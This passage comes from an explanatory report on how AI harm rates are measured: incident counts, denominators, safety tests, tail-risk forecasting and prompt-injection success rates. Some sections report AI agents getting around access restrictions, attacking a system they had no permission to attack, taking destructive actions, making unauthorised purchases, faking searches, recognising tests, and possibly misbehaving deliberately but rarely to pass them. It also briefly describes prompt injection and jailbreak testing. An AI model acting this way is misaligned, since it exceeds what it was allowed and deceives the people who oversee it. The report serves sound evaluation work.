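The ratio fell in all of these versions, and in 35 of the 36 versions that left out two series. The exception was the version without both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, in which incidents rose by a factor of 145.8. Trout and colleagues attribute this largely to missing data for 2023. That is reasonable, but it means the result depends on having at least one of those two series, and the companies' own figures don't support it by themselves.

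Missing data may also have affected the main calculation. Leaving out one of four complete series can raise a plain average by at most a third, in this case from 3.77 to 5.03. The reported maximum is higher, at 5.94, probably because some series start later than others.

The size of the fall depends heavily on what the researchers compare. Public incidents roughly doubled while business spending on models grew 25-fold, so the ratio of incidents to spending fell to 8.7% of its starting value. But spending can grow because companies pay for more expensive models, and it leaves out models that companies run themselves. The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller fall. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell about 12%. The combined index implies a fall of about 56% a year.

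Trout and colleagues warn that their ratio, like OpenAI's 65% cut in failures, doesn't measure the absolute level of risk. It also doesn't show how losses are distributed, and the researchers think the worst incidents are becoming more costly. Use increased 19-fold, so by the break-even rule the ratio would have had to fall by 95% to keep incidents from rising. It fell by 80%, and incidents almost quadrupled as a result.

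The index shows at most that recorded incidents grew more slowly than use between 2023 and 2025. This is useful because the annual totals alone suggest that AI is getting more dangerous. But reading it as a fall in the harm rate requires assuming that the chance of recording a harm stayed about the same, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

### How reporting effort moves the count

The number of accounts a company bans can rise even when misuse falls. Suppose that 10,000 people misuse a chatbot in one year and the company catches 20% of them, so it bans 2,000 accounts. The next year it builds a better detector that catches 60%, and misuse falls by half. It now bans 3,000 accounts, 50% more than before. A rising number of bans can mean more misuse or better enforcement, and outsiders can't tell which without knowing how much misuse the company missed.

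Bans also differ from the other incidents in the index because many bans prevent harm. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that counting them inflates the number of incidents. If companies' detection improved between 2023 and 2025, as seems likely, the true harm rate fell faster than these figures suggest.

Reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house, have the same weakness. Anthropic made none in 2023, which could mean that its users sent or produced no abusive material that year, or that the company was not yet finding it. No percentage increase can be calculated from zero, so the series can't show how fast the problem grew from 2023.

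A change of policy can have an even larger effect. When OpenAI withdrew a feature that let people make shared ChatGPT conversations discoverable, it removed the existing links in bulk. In the data that Trout and colleagues collected, these removals count towards 2024 and make up more than 80% of the moderation actions OpenAI took on its own initiative that year. The researchers excluded them. Including them would have made the 2024 figure at least five times as high.

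Press attention can raise or lower the count of incidents. When AI is in the news, journalists look for more stories about it and contributors send more of them to the databases. The databases can then become news themselves. Abraham and colleagues recount that in early 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post calling deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later *The Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. But as AI becomes routine, a chatbot's mistake is less likely to make the news. Trout and colleagues suspect that this second effect is much stronger. If so, part of the fall in their ratio comes from journalists losing interest.

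The press also covers some companies more than others. According to Stanford HAI, the AI Incident Database leans towards high-visibility cases and English-language media, and this favours stories about products that many readers use. Suppose System A causes 100 harms a day and System B causes 2,000, but the press reports 1 in 10,000 of A's harms and 1 in 1,000 of B's because B is much better known. In a year, A would have about 4 reported incidents and B would have 730. B would seem to cause about 200 times as much harm as A, when it actually causes 20 times as much.

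Dividing by use would not remove this bias. B handles 2,000 times as many queries as A, so its reported incidents per query would be a tenth of A's, but its true harm rate is a hundredth of A's. To correct the comparison, someone would have to estimate how many of each system's harms go unreported, for instance by checking a random sample of conversations from both.

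## Which denominator should a rate use?

Two systems can rank in a different order depending on the unit of use. A chatbot might give one harmful answer per 10,000 messages, and a coding agent might do something harmful in one task per 10,000. A single task can involve hundreds of actions, so comparing the two systems requires rates that use the same unit.

| Denominator | One opportunity for harm | How the rate can mislead |
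|---|---|---|
| Query | A request from a user | A spelling check counts as much as a request that keeps an agent busy all day |
| Message | A reply from the model | A few very long conversations can dominate the rate |
| Conversation | An exchange from start to finish | One bad reply counts the same as ten |
| User | A person, over a stated period | Heavy users have more chances of harm than light ones |
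| Task | A job for an agent from start to finish | Longer jobs have more chances to go wrong |
| Hour of agent work | An hour of running time | A faster agent fits more actions into the hour |
| Token | A word or part of a word that the model handles | A wordier model looks safer |
| Mile | A mile of driving | Some roads are much more dangerous than others |

Tokens are a poor unit for comparing chatbots because models differ in how much they write. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives average answer lengths on HealthBench, a test of health conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three new models it covers, wrote 1,764 characters per answer, and its predecessor GPT-5.5 wrote 2,313. If both gave dangerous advice in the same share of answers, Sol's rate per character would be 31% higher, only because its answers were shorter.

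A rate per message can also be very different from a rate per conversation. In simulated conversations about self-harm with deliberately difficult users, 14.4% of Sol's replies broke OpenAI's policies. If each conversation had ten replies, the share of conversations with at least one such reply could be anywhere from about one in seven to all of them.

A rate per user leaves out people who are harmed by a system they never used, such as someone who sends money to a criminal using a cloned voice. For this kind of fraud, the better denominator is the number of people exposed to it. Mengesha and colleagues suggest estimating that number by combining census data on age with survey data on how often people encounter scams.

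### Three denominators for medical AI

The number of organisations that use AI doesn't measure how often it has a chance to do harm. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, gives hiring as an example. An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences, because employers don't have to disclose it.

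Santoro considers medicine the hardest case and describes three possible denominators. The narrowest is a single model output, such as a risk score, whether or not a clinician sees it. The next is an AI-assisted decision, in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. The broadest is a patient encounter during which any AI system was active, even in a trivial role.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 such encounters in a year, with 40,000 AI-assisted decisions and 2 million outputs, and 20 patients come to harm.

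| Denominator | Harms per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Model output | 0.01 |
| AI-assisted decision | 0.5 |
| Patient encounter | 2 |

According to Santoro, each choice of denominator implies a different theory of who is responsible for harm. Santoro doesn't say who is responsible under each one, but a natural reading is that a rate per output implies that harm is the developer's problem, because it comes from a fault in the model. A rate per decision also reflects how clinicians respond to the advice, and a rate per encounter implies that the hospital is responsible for everything that happens while AI is in use.

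The rate per output is the easiest to manipulate. If the developer made its software produce twice as many background alerts, the rate would halve without any patient being safer. The AI-assisted decision seems the most useful of the three denominators, because it counts the moments when AI can change a patient's care. Most electronic health records don't yet mark these decisions, but Santoro thinks better logging could fix that.

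Even with a well-measured rate, showing that AI caused the harm would take a comparison with similar patients whose doctors had no AI. Santoro also wants hospitals to calculate rates separately by race, gender, insurance status and type of care. The hospital's overall rate of 0.5 harms per 1,000 decisions could be an average of 0.4 for nine-tenths of its patients and 1.4 for the rest.

### Actions and tasks

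An AI agent takes many actions to finish one task, and a small risk per action can add up to a large risk per task. Let p be the chance that an action fails and n the number of actions. If p stays constant and the failures are independent, meaning that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely, then

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Actions in the task | Chance of at least one failure, at 0.1% per action |
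|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |

A developer would have to cut the failure rate per action from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000 to reduce the risk of a failure during a 1,000-action task to 1%.

The longer task also gets more done. A hundred tasks of 10 actions each add up to the same 1,000 actions, with the same 63% chance of at least one failure and the same expected number of failures, which is one. A rate per task can therefore make an agent look more dangerous just because people trust it with longer tasks. But someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a particular task needs to know the risk for the whole task.

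Converting between failure rates per action and per task requires knowing how failures cluster, and independence is a strong assumption. Suppose every task has 1,000 actions. If 0.1% of tasks go wrong at every action and the rest go perfectly, the rate per action is 0.1%, and 0.1% of tasks contain a failure. If every task has exactly one failure, the rate per action is also 0.1%, but all tasks contain a failure.

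Agents may be more likely to misbehave after they run into an obstacle. In tests for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), agents started just after they had met a restriction, such as an access-denied error. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the restriction in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra, its successor, in 19%. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) also note in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. Agents can meet more of these obstacles in a long task, so a rate per action measured on short tasks could underestimate the rate on long ones.

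The same problem arises in medical research. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) assessed the decisions that AI systems made at a series of checkpoints on the way to a diagnosis. Longer cases were more likely to include at least one unsafe decision, so the researchers also reported failures per 100 checkpoints and a version of the results that used only the first two intermediate checkpoints. Every judge found a potentially unsafe decision in most of the cases that ended with an acceptable diagnosis, although the judges disagreed about how severe the harm could be. A rate based only on the final diagnosis would have missed these decisions.

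A short test can't show how an agent behaves late in a long job. Incidents with a long-running model led OpenAI to pause the model's internal use and to conclude that tests should match real tasks in length as well as in kind.

Counting actions also requires records of what agents did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and the companies that deploy agents keep activity logs so that investigators can work out what caused an incident. The same logs would supply the number of actions, tasks and hours, which public incident databases lack.

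### The mix of queries

Even with the same unit, two rates can differ because people ask the two systems for different things. Suppose that a small model fails on 1% of risky queries and 0.01% of ordinary ones, and that 1% of its queries are risky. A frontier model fails half as often on each kind, but 10% of its queries are risky. Their overall failure rates are

small model: (1% × 1%) + (99% × 0.01%) = 0.020%

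frontier model: (10% × 0.5%) + (90% × 0.005%) = 0.055%

The frontier model is safer on both kinds of query, yet its overall rate is almost three times as high. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. When both rates are standardised to the same mix of queries, the frontier model has the lower rate.

| | Small model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| With each model's own mix | 0.020% | 0.055% |
| If 1% of queries were risky for both | 0.020% | 0.010% |
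| If 10% of queries were risky for both | 0.109% | 0.055% |

With either shared mix, the frontier model's rate is half the small model's. But 0.055% is still the right figure for working out how many harms the frontier model causes on the queries it actually receives. The standardised rate is better for choosing which model should answer a given set of queries.

The choice of query mix can also change which model has the lower overall failure rate. If the frontier model instead failed on 0.02% of ordinary queries, twice as often as the small model, its overall rate would be higher than the small model's when 1% of queries were risky and lower when 10% were. The two models would tie at about 2%. An analyst who reports only one standardised rate has in effect chosen which users to give the most weight.

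Williams and colleagues measured how much a change of mix affected ChatGPT. They ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period of use and from that of GPT-5.2, the previous model in their study. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the largest difference was a factor of about 2.5. In the example above, changing the mix alters the frontier model's rate by a factor of 5.5. Two products could easily differ more than two periods of ChatGPT, since a homework helper and a tool for security researchers attract very different requests.

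They also found that a typical rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of that variation came from changes OpenAI made to its system while a model was in use. Even so, a company that compares one week before a launch with one week after could easily mistake ordinary variation for the effect of the new model.

### Replaying the same conversations

A direct way to standardise is to give every model the same conversations. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write a replacement, so they could estimate how often the new model would misbehave before anyone used it. This controls for the mix of queries more finely than sorting them into risky and ordinary, because each model gets the same wording.

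OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, not to changes in what users asked.

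The method was also not clearly better than assuming that rates would stay the same. For GPT-5.4, its forecast was more accurate than the previous model's rate in only 11 of 20 categories. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by at least half, which are the cases where a developer most needs a warning.

Outsiders who can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations can use public ones instead. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) gave 10,000 prompts from WildChat to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each answer contained any misbehaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations. In 53 of the 55 pairs of these models, the same model did better under both methods.

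Agreement between such different methods is encouraging, but Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may mostly measure common faults, such as made-up facts, rather than the serious misbehaviour that Petri is meant to find. They also worry that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out the bias.

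WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and two-thirds of those in the sample contain no more than two messages from the user. About 3% consist only of a greeting, which offers very little opportunity for harm but still counts in the denominator. WildChat was also a poor basis for forecasts about agents. In six categories that mostly concern agents' work, the forecast errors for OpenAI's models were about 37 times as large as in the other categories.

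### Hard tests and ordinary use

Most published safety tests use prompts that developers chose to provoke failures, as OpenAI did for its tests on suicide and self-harm, so failure rates in these tests are far higher than in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues report both rates for GPT-5.4.

| Type of content | Failures on the hard test | Failures per 100,000 replies in ChatGPT | Test rate divided by ChatGPT rate |
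|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,200 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | – |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | – |

No single conversion factor would turn the test results into real rates. On the test, violence looks two and a half times as big a problem as sexual content, but in ChatGPT, violations involving sexual content were eight times as common as those involving violence. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the tests for extremism and non-violent wrongdoing, but it produced both kinds of content in real use.

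Test results can even move in the opposite direction from the rate in use. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, failures on the sexual content test fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the rate in ChatGPT rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies. Replaying old conversations also predicted a fall, so the rise may have come from new kinds of request or from something in the live product that the replay didn't reproduce.

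In 13 comparisons between consecutive models where the real rate changed by at least half, the hard tests correctly predicted the direction of the change 7 times and replay 12 times. Three of the hard tests' six misses were on extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not show a change.

With enough past data, it is possible to estimate a real rate from a test score. Williams and colleagues fitted an equation for each category, using three earlier models:

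log(real rate) = α × log(test failure rate) + β

where α and β are constants that they chose to match the earlier results. Replay still gave better estimates for GPT-5.4 in 6 of 9 categories. Three models are very few for fitting an equation with two constants, and only a developer with access to real traffic can fit it at all.

The GPT-5.6 system card shows the same gap for a newer model. Sol failed on 5.2% of the hard prompts about sexual content, but OpenAI forecast that only 0.07% of its replies in ordinary use would break the same policy. Sol did slightly better than GPT-5.5 on the test, yet the forecast rate was 40% higher than GPT-5.5's. OpenAI ran the test on all three GPT-5.6 models but made a forecast only for Sol, so readers can't tell how the two smaller models, Terra and Luna, would compare in ordinary use.

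The contrast is greater for agents. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol very difficult hacking challenges and planted a tempting shortcut in a system that Sol had no permission to attack. At maximum effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own staff's coding tasks, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Sol in 73, or 0.135%. The two figures cover different behaviour, so difficulty doesn't explain the whole gap. The replay also covered only the last turn of each task, so it would have missed anything Sol might have done earlier.

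GPT-6 Astra never attacked the forbidden system in the hacking test, but the monitor flagged it 34 times in the replayed coding tasks, a little under half as often as it flagged Sol. Someone who saw only the hacking test might think that OpenAI had eliminated the problem.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview also contains both kinds of figure, according to the online notes *Reckless Agentic Behavior*. The model took destructive actions 18–25% of the time in one test of coding work, and failed another test of destructive behaviour 0.8% of the time. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs. Again, the monitoring and the tests measured different behaviours, but even the two tests of destructive behaviour gave rates more than 20 times apart.

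Tests also differ from real use because OpenAI runs many of its tests without safeguards. In a test of office work, GPT-5.6 Luna caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases in 19.7% of cases, and Sol did so in 18.8%. With the default instructions about when to ask the user for confirmation, the rates fell to 7.2% for Luna and 8.0% for Sol. Luna, the smaller model, went from slightly worse than Sol to slightly better, although both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

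Tests can also make a model look too safe, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify which transcripts came from tests. It identified at least 98.9% of those from each type of conventional test, and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests.

Hard tests are also biased when they compare an old model with a new one. OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Other AI models had written the prompts in this test to defeat earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were bound to do worse, as OpenAI acknowledged.

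But replay can't fully replace hard tests. OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure misbehaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and developers still need to know about rare failures that could do great damage.

### Miles driven

Self-driving cars have the best denominator of any AI system, which is miles driven. Santoro points out that companies and regulators can observe both crashes and miles, so they can calculate crashes per million miles and compare that rate across companies and places. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, uses such rates to compare its cars with human drivers.

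A crash rate per mile depends on which miles are driven, just as a rate per query depends on which queries are sent. Suppose that human drivers crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million miles on city streets, and drive equally far on each. Their average is 2.5 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi that drives only on city streets and crashes three times per million miles looks 20% worse than the average human driver, but it crashes 25% less often per mile than humans on the same streets.

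Matching by city and road type may not be enough. If robotaxis do half their driving in a busy centre where people do only a fifth of theirs, a benchmark for the whole city will be too strict. Suppose people crash six times per million miles in the centre and three times elsewhere. Their citywide average is 3.6, but it would be 4.5 if they did half their driving in the centre, as the robotaxis do. Time of day and weather need the same adjustment, and each further division of the data leaves fewer crashes to compare.

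Companies testing self-driving cars in California must report every collision, but many human drivers never report minor ones. If official records contain only half of human drivers' minor collisions, a robotaxi that matches the recorded human rate actually has minor collisions half as often as humans do. An analyst can adjust for missing reports, but overestimating how many are missing makes the robotaxi look safer than it is. Serious crashes are more likely to be recorded, so comparisons based on them depend less on this adjustment.

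The choice of human drivers for the benchmark also matters. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars without automatic braking. That is a reasonable standard if robotaxis replace a cross-section of all driving, but a passenger whose alternative is a sober professional in a new taxi needs a stricter one.

Robotaxis drive some miles empty to reach the next passenger. If 40% of a robotaxi's miles are empty, three crashes per million miles driven is equivalent to five per million miles with a passenger on board. A private car usually makes the same journey without the extra driving. A city that wants to know whether robotaxis would reduce total crashes should therefore compare crashes per passenger journey, including those on empty miles.

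## How do rare and shared failures behave as use grows?

If a system's failure rate stays the same while its use grows, even a very rare failure becomes almost certain to happen to someone. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one across a whole service is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that one query leads to a failure and n is the number of queries from all users. This is the same formula used for the risk of an agent's long task, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that every query goes well. If a system fails on average once in a million queries, the chance of at least one failure is about 63% over a million queries and more than 99.99% over ten million.

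| Queries a day | Expected failures a day | Chance of at least one in a day | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 97.4% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | almost 100% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63.2% | almost 100% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% | almost 100% |

In the first two rows, the chance of a failure in a day is close to the expected number of failures, but the two diverge as the expected number approaches 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses the example of a million queries a day with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, and treats the daily chance and the expected number as roughly equal. But with an average of one harmful answer a day, about 37% of days would have none and some would have several.

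The chance of at least one failure is the right figure when a single failure would be a disaster. It is much less useful for ordinary harms because it can't exceed 100%. If one query in a million fails, a service with 10 million queries a day and one with a billion are both almost certain to have a failure on any given day, although the first would average 10 failures a day and the second 1,000.

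### What a clean test proves

Suppose a developer runs n tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give a clean run 5% of the time is the solution to

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a developer sees no failures in 1,000 tests, they can use the statistical rule of three to say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At 10 million queries a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures a day. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but 1,000 tests are too few to show that.

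The number of tests a developer needs depends on how much people will use the system. To be 95% confident that the system will average no more than one failure a day, the developer must run about three tests for every daily query, with no failures.

| Queries a day | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
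| 2 billion (System B) | 1 in 2 billion | 6 billion |

Even then, a service with exactly one expected failure a day would have at least one failure on 63% of days. Reducing that chance to 1% would take about 100 times as many clean tests, or 3 billion for the service with 10 million queries.

The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real queries and that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/n.

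Williams and colleagues calculated a more conservative upper bound on the rate of new kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. They assumed that their automated audit would detect a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 sampled replies, the audit could rule out new kinds that occurred in more than 0.00286% of replies, or 1 in 35,000. The rule of three would have given a bound almost seven times lower, because it assumes that one appearance is enough. A kind of misbehaviour just below the more conservative bound could still occur about 57,000 times a day on System B.

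The researchers also point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. By the formula above, the chance that it would appear is 9.5%.

Tests against attackers are harder to interpret, because attackers don't behave like a random sample of users. The software developer Willison (2026) discussed a case in which 6,000 attempts to attack an AI system had failed. By the rule of three, attempts of the same kind should succeed less than once in 2,000 tries. But Willison warned that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed.

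A model might also deliberately misbehave only rarely. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, assesses whether the model can intentionally take an action very rarely. A model that can do this could keep its failure rate low enough to pass almost any test of practical size.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a harmful request once may comply if someone repeats it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* measured this with 313 harmful requests, taking each model's single most likely answer to every request and then 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

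| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe after one attempt per request, but not after 10,000. Their ranking reportedly changes at around 1,000 attempts. Someone relying on a short test can therefore pick the wrong model for a service where many people will make the same request.

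Generating 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also used a method called importance sampling. They altered a copy of the model to make harmful answers more common, took samples from the copy and corrected for the change. If the copy gives a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original does, each appearance counts as one thousandth. This gave about the same estimates as ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But the method requires access to the model's internal calculations, which outsiders don't have for most commercial systems.

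### Forecasting failures before they happen

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will probably look safe if someone tries it once, but it is much more dangerous than one at 1 in a billion.

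They then look at the most dangerous queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. With 1,000 test queries, they can estimate Q(100) and Q(1,000) directly, but not Q(100,000).

To get from one to the other, the researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for the highest scores log S(ψ) is often close to a straight line:

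log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, gives a reason to expect this pattern for many distributions. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. They then set S to 1/n to find the score that one query in n should reach, −(log n + b)/a, and convert that score back into a probability.

Suppose the line passes through Q(100) = 1 in a million and Q(1,000) = 1 in 10,000. These are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrank by a third when n grew tenfold. Because the line is straight, the exponent loses a third of its remaining size each time n grows tenfold again.

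| One query in | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶, or 0.0001% | test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴, or 0.01% | test |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7% | forecast |

In this example the test would almost certainly contain no failures, but among 100,000 queries to a service we should expect one that produces the behaviour about once in every 60 attempts.

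Jones and colleagues use the extended line to forecast three kinds of risk.

| Risk | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among n queries |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50% |
| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one failure if the model answers each of n queries once |

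Aggregate risk is the probability that at least one of n queries elicits a harmful response. If the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, which may differ, the aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). It can be high even when each query is fairly safe. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the aggregate risk is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

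For the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 of these queries and compared them with what happened on 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both models before safety training. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the test scores, not just the highest.

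| Average error, in powers of ten | Straight line | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, which is large for a safety decision. The errors also varied widely. Of the worst-query forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten. If the average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000.

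The direction of the error also matters, because a forecast that is too low makes a system look safer than it is. The straight line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. An unbiased method would do so half the time, so the straight line tended to overestimate the risk.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence. This takes little computation but misses answers that give the same information in different words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for useful instructions. The average error was a factor of 1.5 (0.17 powers of ten). The error was small partly because a probability estimated from 100 to 500 answers can't be extremely small, which leaves less room for error.

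The forecasts depend on test queries and real queries coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the distributions differ, though they note that attackers may adapt to the model and that people may find new uses for it. Their largest deployments were also at most 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas a popular chatbot could get a billion queries in a day, a million times as many as a test of 1,000.

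### When the straight line fails

More recent work suggests that the forecasts can be much too optimistic on real conversations. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat collection. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

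Schwarzer and Niekum trace the error to several causes. Chance usually raises the forecast slightly. If the true tail bends away from the line, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. The most worrying cause is a rare kind of query that the test misses, because the line then describes only the ordinary queries.

To show this, they built an experiment in which a model had to keep a password secret. Especially effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 prompts had about a 94% chance of containing at least one. This may also explain why Jones and colleagues saw fewer underestimates. Their queries about each substance came from a single set of instructions to one model and were probably more alike than real users' prompts.

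Schwarzer and Niekum solve this by training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60, so the typical error became roughly eight times smaller. The worst-case chance of a leak also fell. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so it isn't clear whether the method would work on a frontier model. They also warn that a model trained to lower a risk score may learn to fail in ways the score doesn't measure.

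*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages instead of extrapolating. The researchers start with random prompts, keep the ones that produce the most extreme answers and search for similar prompts that do at least as badly. If each stage keeps the worst 10%, a failure that takes four stages to reach has a probability of about 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The method can work with as few as 200 answers and doesn't require access to the model's internals, so the researchers could use it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

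But the prompts are strings of word fragments generated by a mathematical rule, not questions people ask. Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities shouldn't be taken as estimates of how often a failure happens in real use. The study also covered only overlong and repetitive answers, which waste computing power but are less serious than the failures Jones and colleagues studied. The method is better for comparing models on the same artificial prompts than for predicting how many harms will occur.

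### Success after one attempt and after many

An attacker can usually try again after a failure, and one success may be enough, so some system cards now report the attack success rate after several attempts as well as after one. The figures below are for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a test by the security firm Gray Swan. The second column shows what the at-least-one formula predicts from the success rate of a single attempt.

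| Attempts | Attacks that succeeded | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The formula works fairly well for 10 attempts but greatly overestimates the success rate for 100. A likely reason is that some targets are much easier to attack than others. If each attempt succeeded 9.4% of the time against half of the targets and never against the other half, the overall success rate would be 4.7% after one attempt, 31% after 10 and 50% after 100. Even so, a reader who saw only the 4.7% would badly underestimate the danger from a persistent attacker.

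The success of attacks also depends heavily on the kind of task. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, attacks never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

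Newer models seem to resist these attacks better. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external prompt injection benchmark. But this only compares it with Anthropic's earlier models, and a user of an agent needs to know how likely an attack is to succeed within the number of attempts a real attacker could make.

Comparing companies is harder because they report different measures. VentureBeat's comparison of safety documents from spring 2026 found that Anthropic gave prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.8 after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and after 1 and 200 attempts on coding and computer use. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 on a different test, and Google published no prompt injection results for Gemini 3. If one company reports the attack success rate after one attempt and another reports it after 100, the second will probably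 look worse even if its model is safer.

### When many users fail together

So far, the calculations have mostly treated failures as independent. But millions of people can use the same model, and a single fault can affect many of them at once. If each user's risk stays the same, such a shared failure changes how much the number of harms varies, but not its average.

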